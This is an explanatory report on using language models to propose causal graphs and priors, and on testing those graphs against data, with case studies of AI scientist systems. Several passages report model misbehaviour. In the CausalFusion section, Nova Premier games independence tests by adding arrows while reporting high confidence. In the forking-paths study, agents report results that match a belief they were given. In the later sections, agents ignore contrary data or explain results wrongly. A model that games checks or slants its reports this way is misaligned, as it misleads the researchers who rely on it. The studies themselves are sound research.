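With the false arrows, three models did worse and GPT-5.4 did better, though its improvement probably has little to do with the arrows. Each arrow changes the prompt for only one variable, yet three arrows into three different variables each lowered the squared error by about 2.8 or more, from a total of only 3.8. The changed equations can't account for all of these reductions, which add up to more than the original error. GPT-5.4 must therefore also have answered some unchanged prompts differently, and this instability is itself a problem for researchers.

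Changing the units revealed a similar weakness. In a graph of substances measured in patients with a wasting syndrome, the researchers replaced micromolar with nanomolar, a unit 1,000 times smaller. When cause and effect are both concentrations, the correct coefficient stays the same because the factor of 1,000 cancels out. Yet GPT-5.4's total error on the raw coefficients fell from 17.0 to 8.1, so a researcher using it would have got a noticeably different prior depending on the unit they chose. The other models' errors changed much less.

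### Why twenty answers can be worth one

Multiplying together the prior distributions from repeated queries, or from several models, treats the replies as independent studies, which they are not. Suppose that 20 replies each give an effect of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying the distributions reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/√20, or 0.022. Combining that prior with the small study's estimate of 0.1 gives a posterior mean of 0.48, so the study barely changes the estimate.

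The replies are not independent, because the models learned from many of the same texts. If a well-known paper overstates an effect, every model that learned from it may overstate the effect too. When K replies have errors with variance s² and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average is

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With ρ = 0.95 and K = 20, the variance of the replies' average is 0.95s², so the 20 replies carry about as much information as one. The standard deviation of the average is 0.098, not the 0.022 it would be if the replies were independent. A nominal 95% interval based on 0.022 would contain the true value only about 35% of the time.

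A correlation of 0.95 is realistic. Zou and Liu found error correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across rephrased prompts and 0.89 to 0.99 between Claude and Gemini. The average of 20 replies from Gemini was no closer to the truth than a single reply. When they multiplied the 20 distributions for the diabetes data, the share of coefficients inside the nominal 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10%. Claude was the only frontier model in these tests, so the correlation between two frontier models could be lower.

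AutoElicit's mixture avoids this false precision because its variance never falls below the average variance of the replies. But it doesn't correct the centre. Zou and Liu averaged 60 replies to 20 rephrased prompts and found no improvement in the centre either. A bias that all the models share can't be detected from their replies alone, so no way of combining the replies can remove it. A researcher who has trial results for some of the effects can measure the models' errors on those and use the size of the errors to set the spread for the rest.

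## How can a proposed causal graph be checked against data?

Suppose a language model proposes that a long commute raises stress, that stress raises blood pressure, and that nothing else links commuting to blood pressure. This chain, commuting → stress → blood pressure, implies that commuting and blood pressure are independent given stress, which a researcher who has measured all three can test.

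### Testing the independences a graph implies

If the relationships are linear, the correlation between the ends of a chain is the product of the correlations along it. Suppose commuting and stress correlate at 0.6, and stress and blood pressure at 0.5. The chain then predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between commuting and blood pressure. If the data show 0.45 instead, some association remains after holding stress fixed. The partial correlation measures it:

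(0.45 − 0.30) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.15 / 0.69 ≈ 0.22.

With 400 people, the usual test (Fisher's z) gives a value of 4.4. If the chain were right, chance would produce a value that extreme in about one in 80,000 samples, so the test rejects the chain. With 40 people, the value would be only 1.3, which chance would produce in almost one in five samples, so the test would not reject the same wrong graph.

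The reversed chain, in which high blood pressure causes stress and stress lengthens commutes, also predicts a correlation of 0.30, as does the fork in which stress causes both high blood pressure and longer commutes. The three graphs are Markov equivalent, so the data reject all of them together. If the observed correlation had been 0.30, it would have been consistent with all three.

A failed test also doesn't show what is wrong. Commuting might raise blood pressure directly, because people sit for longer, or low income might cause both long commutes and high blood pressure. The chain could even be right and the stress questionnaire poor. If a third of the variation in its scores were noise, the correlations with true stress would be 0.73 and 0.61. Their product is 0.45, so a correct chain would produce the observed numbers.

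Larger graphs imply many independences at once, because each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) calls this rule the causal Markov condition. For the basketball graph, it gives the same three independences that PC used to remove edges.

For every pair of variables without an arrow between them, the graph implies at least one conditional independence that can be tested against data. If a language model drew the graph from variable names alone, all of these tests provide new evidence. They provide weaker evidence for a graph that the PC algorithm built from the same data, because the algorithm already used the independences it found there to place the edges. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) looks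 for further tests that could expose errors in a learned graph. In one of its toy examples, only one test would reveal the error, and a simple method for choosing extra tests misses that test.

### Why a useful graph fails some tests

Even a correct graph should fail about 5% of its conditional independence tests at the usual significance level. In the Hepar2 liver graph, 2,292 of the 2,415 pairs of variables are unconnected, so one test per unconnected pair would produce about 115 failures by chance. The real error rate may be higher, because no conditional independence test keeps its stated error rate for every kind of data.

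A graph that sensibly leaves out negligible effects can look worse as the sample grows, because tests on very large samples detect even tiny correlations. With 10,000 rows, a partial correlation of 0.02 is enough to fail a test.

In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) measured failure rates for three graphs they treated as correct. Two are consensus graphs, and the third is a record of which cloud services call which, with the directions reversed.

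| Subject | Variables | Arrows | Rows of data | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in immune cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% |
| Delays in cloud services | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% |

A researcher who accepted a failure rate of at most 5% would reject all three. Hidden common causes and complicated relationships between variables probably explain some of the failures, and the reference graphs may also contain errors.

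### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

Eulig and colleagues instead measure whether a graph fails fewer tests than it would if its variable names were in random places:

1. A program lists the independences that the graph implies, tests each one and counts the failures.
2. It shuffles the variable names but leaves the arrows where they are. In a shuffled basketball graph, height and basketball might both affect sex, and sex might affect nutrition.
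3. It tests the shuffled graph on the same data and counts the failures again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the proposed graph.
5. It also calculates how many of the shuffled graphs are Markov equivalent to the proposed one. If more than 5% are, the comparison can't say much.

Shuffling changes neither the number of tests nor the number of variables each test holds fixed, so the comparison is fair. If step 5 raises no problem, a graph with a p-value above 0.05 counts as falsified. A graph with a lower p-value passes the test but could still be wrong.

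Step 5 rules out many small graphs. The four variable names in the basketball graph can be arranged in 24 ways, and swapping sex with nutrition changes nothing, so two of the 24 versions (8.3%) are equivalent to the original. The p-value therefore can't fall below 0.05, however much data there is. For a chain of three variables the share is a third, so the permutation test can't be used to assess the commuting chain, although a single independence test on 400 people decisively rejects it.

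All three graphs in the table passed, including the car graph, which failed half of its tests. On the protein data, graphs from the discovery algorithms NOTEARS and CAM were no better on average than shuffled ones, while those from a third algorithm, LiNGAM, passed.

The test starts from the assumption that the graph is no better than a shuffled one, so too little data makes a graph more likely to fail rather than pass. With only ten rows of data, even the true graphs of ten variables tended to fail.

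A graph can pass this test and still contain many errors. On the real data sets, simulated experts' graphs failed once they had about 0.5 errors per true arrow. On simulated data, and at a stricter significance level, graphs failed consistently only once they had about 1.5 errors per true arrow. GPT-4o's whole-graph drafts had about one error per true arrow on CausalGraphBench, which is between these two thresholds. A draft of that quality could pass in some settings and still be a poor guide to which variables to adjust for.

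### Letting a model revise its graph after failed tests

In *CausalFusion*, Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues describe a system that returns these test results to the language model. The model drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables, and a program reports which independences failed, which arrows look unnecessary, and how the graph compares with shuffled versions. The model then revises the graph and outputs an explanation of its changes and a confidence score. The loop stops when the score reaches 0.80 or after five rounds.

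The researchers tried this on data about congestion at Amazon delivery stations, for which company experts had drawn the reference graph, and on simulated data about an online shop. The table gives Hamming distances from the reference graph.

| Model | Delivery stations, first draft | Delivery stations, final | Online shop, first draft | Online shop, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
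| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Nova Premier | 11 | 17 | 5 | 18 |

Feedback helped Nova Pro but made Nova Premier's graphs much worse, even though Nova Premier reported confidence of 1.00 and 0.95 in them. Nova Premier was also highly consistent, producing an average of two different graphs in 20 repeated runs on the shop data, compared with 16 for Claude.

Casadei and colleagues found that Nova Premier put much more weight on improving the test results than the other models did. It seems to have done this by adding arrows. The experts' graph of the delivery stations has only seven arrows, so missing and reversed arrows can explain at most seven of the 17 errors, and the remaining ten or more must be false arrows. Adding arrows makes independence tests easier to pass because each pair the model joins removes an independence claim that could fail.

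A log from one of Nova Pro's runs shows how a sound test can lead a model away from the experts' graph. In the fourth round, the model's graph of the delivery stations had failed 68% of its tests, even though five of its six arrows matched the experts' graph. One failed test concerned two planning figures, a weekly capacity request and a daily capacity target, which the graph implied were independent. Both presumably depend on expected demand, which is not in the graph. The experts' graph shows no cause for either figure, so it implies the same independence and would fail the same test. A model that added an arrow between the two figures would improve its test results but match the experts' graph less closely.

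KaPatel and colleagues let the model disregard test results more freely. Their program corrects the p-values for the number of tests before passing the discrepancies to GPT-5.2, which can leave the graph unchanged where the evidence is weak. This protects correct claims from bad tests, but it also lets the model keep a wrong arrow that it judges plausible.

*CauScientist* (2026), which presents the score-based search described earlier, criticises an older loop, Causal Modelling Agents, for having no statistical rule to stop the model from making the graph worse. A rule based on the BIC would have discouraged Nova Premier's strategy, but it would not have helped with the two planning figures, because joining them does improve the fit.

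### Keeping count of the attempts

Repeated revision also gives a wrong graph more chances to pass by luck. A graph with randomly placed names passes the permutation test about 5% of the time. If a model tries five unrelated graphs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 graphs, it is 64%. A model that can see which tests failed should need fewer attempts to produce a graph that passes.

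Readers can't tell from the final graph how many attempts came before it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that this can be a serious problem in data analysis more generally. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a data set, a question and a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The researchers never asked for a particular result.

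Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine, and the agents then tended to report results that matched their beliefs. Some of the gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration was unrelated to attitudes. In one run, an agent with a pro-immigration belief found a slightly negative association and attributed it to differences between countries that needed to be adjusted for. An agent with the opposite belief took a similar result as evidence of harm.

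An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and most human reviewers approved 31 of the 40 they checked. Reviewing only the final analysis would therefore have missed the problem. Miao and colleagues recommend logging every analysis and calculating an "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Logging rejected causal graphs would serve the same purpose.

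Holding back data is a simpler protection. The model revises its graph on one part of the data, and the researcher tests the final version once on the rest. This test is less sensitive because it uses less data. With 200 of the 400 commuters held back, the test of the chain would give a value of 3.1 instead of 4.4, which is still enough to reject the chain.

The same precaution applies to effect estimates. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) explain in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* why choosing a graph and estimating an effect on the same rows makes confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should. Suppose a study measures ten unrelated variables in 100 people. About two of the 45 pairs will be significantly correlated by chance, with correlations of at least 0.2. If the algorithm draws an arrow for each of these pairs, the usual 95% interval for every arrow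 will exclude the true value of zero.

If there is too little data to split, the researcher can instead divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidate graphs. With five candidates, this means using 99% intervals instead of 95% ones, which makes them about 31% wider. With all 543 possible graphs of four variables, the intervals are twice as wide. The count must include every graph the procedure could have chosen, not just the ones it tried. Having the language model list a few candidates before anyone looks at the data therefore keeps the intervals much narrower. Gradu and colleagues also propose adding random noise to the choice of graph, so that it depends less on the particular rows in the dataset. In their experiments, this worked better than splitting the data when there were many variables relative to the sample size.

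Sometimes data arrive in stages and the researcher wants to keep testing one graph. POPPER, a system by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, handles repeated tests by converting each p-value into an e-value. One version of the formula is

e = 1 / (2√p).

The researcher multiplies the e-values and can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the product is 20 or more, regardless of when they decide to stop. For example, p-values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.001 convert to e-values of 0.71, 5 and 15.8, whose product is 56, enough to reject the hypothesis. Three p-values of 0.05 give a product of only 11, which is too low to reject it. If the model revises the graph, the hypothesis has changed, so the product has to start again from 1.

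The guarantee holds only if each test uses data that played no part in choosing it and the hypothesis under test implies what the test checks. Huang and colleagues rely partly on language models to ensure the second condition, and this can go wrong. In one example, the hypothesis to reject was that the gene ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, an immune signal, and one test looked for a correlation between the two across tissues. Both are typical of immune cells, so tissues with more of these cells could show a correlation even if neither affected the other.

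### Carrying the remaining uncertainty into the answer

Several graphs will usually pass the tests, and they may require different analyses. Socioeconomic position, for example, could be a confounder of drinking and death or a mediator between them. Suppose the estimated risk ratio is 1.3 with adjustment for socioeconomic position and 1.6 without it. Reporting both estimates, with the assumption behind each, is more informative than reporting only their average, 1.45, which is right under neither graph.

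In other cases, one adjustment set is valid under most of the candidate graphs. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (Hu and van der Pas, 2025) adds up the probabilities of all the graphs in which a set is valid. Here is an invented example about the effect of exercise on blood pressure.

| Candidate graph | Probability | Adjust for income | Adjust for income and diet |
|---|---|---|---|
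| Income is a confounder; diet affects only blood pressure | 50% | Valid | Valid |
| Income is a confounder; diet is a mediator | 30% | Valid | Invalid |
| Income and diet are both confounders | 20% | Invalid | Valid |
| Total probability of being valid | | 80% | 70% |

Both adjustment sets are valid in the most probable graph, so a researcher who used only that graph would have no reason to prefer either. Summing over all three graphs favours adjusting for income alone. The sum does not account for the size of the bias when a set is invalid, so a researcher might still choose the other set if omitting diet would cause a larger bias.

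Hu and van der Pas assume that the researcher knows which variables are connected and is unsure only of the directions. They argue that discovery algorithms make most of their mistakes about directions. Language models seem to have the opposite weakness, since in Kitson and Constantinou's tests they missed true arrows far more often than they reversed them. When a language model proposes the graph, the candidate graphs should therefore differ in which arrows they include as well as in their directions.

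An older rule by VanderWeele and Shpitser, which Hu and van der Pas describe, requires less knowledge of the graph. The rule is to adjust for every observed pre-treatment variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. If any set of the observed variables is valid for adjustment, this one is too. But if an important confounder is unmeasured, adjusting for variables that affect only the treatment, such as distance to a gym, can make the bias worse.

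A small error in the graph can still ruin the estimate. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, note that one missing confounding arrow can reverse a decision even when the graph's F1 score is close to one. A graph with 49 of the 50 true arrows and no false ones scores 0.99, but the missing arrow may be a confounding one, such as the arrow from income to exercise.

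The CALVER system checks only whether a proposed adjustment set is valid in a given graph. In a test of the system, language models generated a batch of eight answers to each question. In 39% of the batches that contained a valid answer, the most common answer was invalid, partly because the valid answers split the vote. CALVER chose a valid answer in 69% of those cases. A program should therefore do this step, although it doesn't test whether the graph itself is true.

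*CAUSALGUARD* (2026), published in May, carries uncertainty about the graph into an interval for the effect:

1. A language model gives each possible arrow a probability. A program draws many graphs from these probabilities, keeps to any known time order, and removes arrows for which the data show no clear dependence.
2. Each graph receives a weight based on its BIC and the language model's probabilities. Graphs that lead to the same adjustment set pool their weights.
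3. The program makes a noisy estimate of the effect for each person under each adjustment set, then averages the estimates using the weights.
4. It uses held-back data to widen the interval until it should contain 90% of these averaged estimates. This is conformal prediction, which Hobor and colleagues used to correct language models' stated intervals.

The 90% guarantee covers the averaged estimate, not the true effect. The method assumes no hidden confounders, so if every adjustment set omits the same confounder, the interval will reliably contain a biased value.

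On two data sets with known effects, the 90% intervals contained the true effect 99.9% and 97.1% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Compared with conformal intervals that ignored the graph, they were still 40% narrower on the first data set, which covers a programme for infants, but about 75% wider on the second, which covers proteins.

The language model contributed little to these results. Replacing its probabilities with uniform or inverted ones changed the width by less than 7% on real data, even with only 50 or 200 rows, but the width varied by 27% to 38% on simulated data with deliberately ambiguous structure. In another test, CausalGuard avoided adjusting for an added collider, and forcing the adjustment in a simpler method reduced coverage to 82%. But CausalGuard was also given the fact that the collider came after treatment, so a rule about time order was enough to exclude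 it.

### What independence tests miss

Some errors leave no trace in the independences, and others leave one too faint to detect. Each needs a different check.

| Error that can survive the tests | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| A graph with so many arrows that it implies few independences | Count the implied independences; compare scores that penalise extra arrows |
| A missing arrow for a weak effect | Calculate the test's power; collect more data |
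| An unmeasured confounder | A negative control or a randomised experiment |
| A reversed arrow in an equivalent graph | Time order, a new population, an unusual event or an experiment |

A graph that joins all 12 of its variables to one another has 66 arrows and implies no independences, so it can't fail an independence test. The median published health graph has 12 variables and 29 arrows, which leaves 37 pairs unconnected, and each of these implies an independence that the data could contradict. Reporting the number of unconnected pairs beside the test results shows how demanding the test was.

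Tests on small samples can also miss weak effects. If the true partial correlation is 0.1, a test on 100 people has only about a 17% chance of detecting it, and reaching 80% power takes nearly 800 people. A model that removes every arrow without significant support will therefore delete many real effects in a small study.

Negative controls can reveal hidden confounding. Suppose people who take a supplement have less heart disease after adjustment for age and income. The researcher then runs the same analysis with road accidents as the outcome, which the supplement should not affect. If supplement users also have 20% fewer accidents, they probably differ from non-users in some way that the adjustment missed, such as being more cautious. The studies of placebo pills described earlier found a similar pattern.

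Assuming that a negative control is valid is itself a causal claim. A supplement that improved eyesight, for example, could really prevent accidents, and the control would then be invalid. *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)* (2022) searches data for valid controls and uses pairs of them to correct for hidden confounding. In its simulations, a randomly chosen pair was valid only 50% or 34% of the time, depending on the graph, and using randomly chosen pairs left substantial bias. A language model could suggest candidate controls, but they would need the same scrutiny as the causal arrows it proposes.

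Data from a new population can help show which way a causal link runs. In the earlier invented survey, 20% of people drank heavily, and 80% of heavy drinkers slept badly, compared with 30% of the others. Suppose that in another town half of the people drink heavily, but the 80% and 30% stay the same. If drinking disturbs sleep, only the amount of drinking differs between the towns. If poor sleep causes drinking, the second town must have more bad sleepers, and the share of them who drink heavily must be 73% instead of 40%, just enough to keep the other two percentages the same. The first explanation is simpler, provided that causes work the same way in both towns.

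A single unusual event can sometimes be enough to test a causal graph. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) starts from the principle that a weak outlier rarely causes a strong one. Suppose engineers know that a fault began in a database, and that the website was then slower than it is 99.98% of the time. A graph with an arrow from database to website can explain this. In the reversed graph, the database can't affect the website, so the slowness would have to be a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The engineers can therefore reject the reversed graph, even though ordinary observations fit both graphs equally well. The calculation doesn't hold if they picked the event because the website was slow. They also have to know where the fault began, or at least the number of places where it could have begun.

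An experiment is the most direct way to check which variable causes which. Suppose researchers randomly assign some commuters to a programme that lowers stress and affects nothing else directly. The three equivalent graphs then predict different results.

| Graph | Commuting time | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting → stress → blood pressure | No change | Changes |
| Blood pressure → stress → commuting | Changes | No change |
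| Commuting ← stress → blood pressure | Changes | Changes |

An experiment can also test a missing arrow. In an example from *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026), a graph implies that extra caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once their courseload is held fixed. If grades change when researchers vary only the caffeine, the graph is wrong. If they don't, the study may still have been too small to detect an effect.

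## What happens when an AI's causal model steers experiments and decisions?

In most of the work described so far, a language model answers a question, such as which variables to adjust for, and a researcher decides what to do with the answer. Some newer systems, often called AI scientists, make that decision too. Their conclusions at each step determine which experiment or analysis they run next, which variables they measure and which result they report.

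*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name, built by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives the system a data set and a broad objective. In each cycle, it runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses, adds summaries of the results to a shared "world model", and uses it to choose the next tasks. A run can last 12 hours. The world model seems closer to a shared notebook than to a model that predicts the results of actions, but its contents still steer the research.

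Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for data analyses and 82.1% for claims from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined the two. Judging from the percentages, that last group had 19 statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

Causal interpretations tend to be combined statements of this kind. In one run on the brains of cooled mice, Kosmos concluded that cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data couldn't settle this, because the data included the amount of each substance but not how fast the cells were making it. In a loop, the next cycle can start from a conclusion like this.

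### How a false arrow can hide the evidence against itself

Old papers credit the supplement in the earlier example with preventing heart disease. Suppose that it does nothing, and that richer people take it more often and also have healthier hearts. An AI system has learned the false causal arrow from those papers and gives it a probability of 95%. Its graph leaves out income. The numbers below are invented.

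1. The system looks for the most informative experiment. A decisive test of a claim with a probability of 95% yields 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a claim at 50%. The system therefore treats the arrow as settled and investigates how the supplement works.
2. It chooses what to measure. It pays for blood tests of inflammation and doesn't record income, which has no place in its graph.
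3. It finds less inflammation among people who take the supplement. This result has a probability of 80% if the supplement works and 70% if it doesn't, because richer people have less inflammation anyway. But without income in its graph, the system puts the second figure at 5%. The result then seems to favour the arrow by 16 to 1, and the arrow's probability rises to 99.7%. The correct figure is 95.6%.
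4. A charity gives the supplement to a whole town, and heart disease doesn't fall. This is 20 times more probable if the supplement doesn't work, yet the system's probability only drops to 94%. Without the mistake in step 3, it would have dropped to 52%, and a direct test of the supplement would have become the obvious next experiment.
5. The system reports that the supplement prevents heart disease by reducing inflammation. Anyone who reruns its analysis will get the same numbers, and nobody can find the error in the data set because income isn't in it.

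The system applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. Recent models may well be capable of this. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models calculate probabilities exactly when the problem determines the right answer, and stay consistent over ten or more data points. But the 5% the system used as an input was wrong because it came from the faulty graph, and correct arithmetic couldn't fix that.

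There is some evidence that real systems rarely overturn their most confident claims. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that gives each hypothesis a starting probability and records every piece of evidence that changes it. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. The researchers note that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough.

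### Do agents change their answers when the data change?

One way to tell these explanations apart is to alter the data so that the familiar answer is wrong. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did this in October with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They ran the same agents on versions of each data set in which the evidence for the right answer was intact, missing or reversed.

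Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they got 83% right with no data. When the evidence supported a different answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and the original one in 30%. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. The agent noticed the gene was missing and chose it anyway, calling it "the only option left".

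Zhang and Li also counted how often an agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The Claude agents did all three only 41% of the time. Accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to which agent was using the data. Sonnet 5 got every original question right but did all three in 31% of cases, while the weaker Haiku 4.5 did so in 56%.

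Familiar names seem to be a large part of the problem. On the ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data but often gave the familiar answer instead. Most of the runs that kept the familiar answer never mentioned a conflict, so there is little sign that they distrusted the data for contradicting textbook biology, as a biologist might. The questions were few and mostly not about causes, so the percentages may not apply to causal claims.

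*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents work rather than their answers, using records from more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. Agents failed to use a result they had gathered in 68% of the records, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%. These models are older than the ones Zhang and Li tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, so some labels may be wrong. Ignoring a result is less serious in a routine workflow, where it happened in 82% of records, than in work that tests hypotheses, where it happened in 60%.

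### Kosmos and radiation biology

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. For each one, it tested whether the genes Kosmos had picked did better than genes picked at random. The second hypothesis named two genes, so there were four claims to test.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict |
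|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells switch on p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% of five-gene sets | Not supported |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% of single genes | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% of single genes | Supported |
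| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613, where 0.5 is chance | 1.7% of twelve-gene sets | Uncertain |

The twelve-gene claim is uncertain because Nusrat and Nusrat found that 37% of random gene sets had at least as large an effect on risk. They suspect the twelve genes mostly reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, which many other gene sets would also reflect.

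Nusrat and Nusrat call the first hypothesis refuted, but four cell lines are too few to refute it. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and 18 of these (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction, which is close to the 75.6% they found. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The test does show that Kosmos had no good evidence for the claim.

The success with CDO1 also calls for caution. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data that Kosmos had analysed, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 did at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos had searched the data for strongly correlated genes, it would probably have found one like this whether or not the gene mattered. Kosmos also proposed CDO1 as an upstream regulator, which is a causal claim, but the test establishes only a correlation. Researchers could test the causal claim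 by switching the gene off in some cells and then irradiating them.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also find a real pattern and explain it wrongly. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Steven Eulig, not the Eulig who co-wrote the permutation test described earlier, gave coding agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. One method that works is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one, which is higher for muons.

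Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times under four sets of instructions. With open-ended instructions, none of the five agents settled on this measure. Three of them calculated a similar one, the share of photons that arrive in the first 20–25% of an event's own duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separated the particles well. The agents explained that electrons produce a compact burst of light and therefore a sharper start.

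Their own data contradict this explanation. The share of photons arriving in the first nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, so the muons had the sharper start. The agents' measure worked because an electron event produced about eight times as many photons, which made a few very late ones more likely. Those late photons stretched the event's duration, so most of the others fell into its first quarter. At 25 metres the photon counts were similar and the difference in the measure disappeared (0.51 for both particles), which a physicist who accepted the agents' explanation would have had no reason to expect.

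An agent that rejects one false claim can still make another. Eulig wrongly told one agent that electrons would have the larger early share. The agent checked the data and rejected this, but then chose a different measure and defended it by saying that muon light is spread over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own figure was 6.73. Similarly, one of Chauhan's agents reported the familiar drag law even though its own estimate contradicted it.

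Eulig found that Claude reached a correct result but explained it wrongly in 4 of the 20 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did so in 3 of 8. A five-step procedure that included challenging the conclusions seemed to help Claude, which made no such errors in five runs, but each Gemini model still made one. When Eulig supplied the correct measure, all five Claude agents used it properly and noted where it became unreliable.

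Eulig also proposes a simple check. The researcher uses the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions the agent didn't use as support, then tests the prediction. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. Only recalculating the correct measure exposed the other three, and a scientist working on a new problem wouldn't have that measure. Eulig designed both checks after identifying the errors, so their success rate on new cases is unknown. Passing them also doesn't prove that an explanation is right.

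The study is small and covers one simulation, and Eulig alone judged which explanations were wrong. Eulig therefore claims only that the problem exists and doesn't estimate how common it is. The models it tested are also no longer the newest.

### Causal graphs from hospital records

A hospital that wants to discharge patients sooner may have a dozen ideas and the resources to try one or two. Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, used language models to rank eleven ideas at a public hospital in San Francisco. The model draws a separate causal graph for each patient, in which an arrow means that one event had to wait for another. Each event happens at

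time of event = latest time among its direct causes + waiting time.

Suppose a patient can leave the hospital one hour after a social worker has visited and a heart scan report has arrived. The visit is at hour 60 and the report arrives at hour 72, so the patient leaves at hour 73. If the hospital speeds up the scan so that the report arrives at hour 24, the patient still has to wait for the social worker and leaves at hour 61, which saves 12 hours. A causal graph missing the arrow from the social worker's visit to discharge would predict a saving of 48 hours, four times the actual saving.

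To estimate the effect of an idea, the system treats each patient's events in three ways:

1. It copies the original times of events that the change can't affect.
2. A language model estimates new waiting times for the events that the change targets directly. No data exist for these, because the hospital has never tried the change.
3. A timing model predicts the later events from the records of similar patients.

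GPT-5-mini drew 1,531 graphs with an average of 14 events and 21 arrows each. Its instructions required it to quote the patient's chart so that a reviewer can look up the basis for each graph. Drawing a graph from a patient's chart is easier than drawing one from variable names, because clinical notes often state why something happened, for example that a doctor started antibiotics for an infection seen on a scan. But the doctor who wrote the quoted statement may have been wrong about the cause.

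Five experts from the hospital's improvement team checked graphs for 24 cases. They accepted 92% of the model's arrows for one idea and 94% for another. The model had drawn 80% and 86% of the arrows they thought belonged there. In 19 of the 24 cases, correcting the graph didn't change the estimated time saved. These figures may be somewhat high, because the experts corrected the model's graphs instead of drawing their own, and all five co-wrote the paper.

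Four clinicians also reviewed the rankings. The system ranked faster responses from consulting specialists first, with an estimated 18.9 hours saved per patient screened, and prioritizing scans that delay discharge second, with 15.6 hours. Three of the four clinicians put these two in the same order. They thought the model overestimated how often an early social worker visit could remove the obstacles to discharge.

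The hospital hadn't carried out any of the eleven changes, so nobody knows whether the estimates are right. In the study, the model's graphs and rankings largely agreed with experts' opinions, but those experts could share its mistakes. The best timing model was wrong by an average of 24.1 hours per event, compared with 28.3 hours for assuming no delay. Such errors matter less when averaged over many patients, provided they aren't all in the same direction. Vossler and colleagues also note that speeding up one patient's scan may delay another's, so the true savings could be smaller. The hospital could test the top-ranked change directly by trying it on a few wards and comparing them with the others.

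### Can people check what these systems report?

The hospital's experts could check individual arrows because there were only a few, each with a quotation. This kind of checking could fail for several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others.

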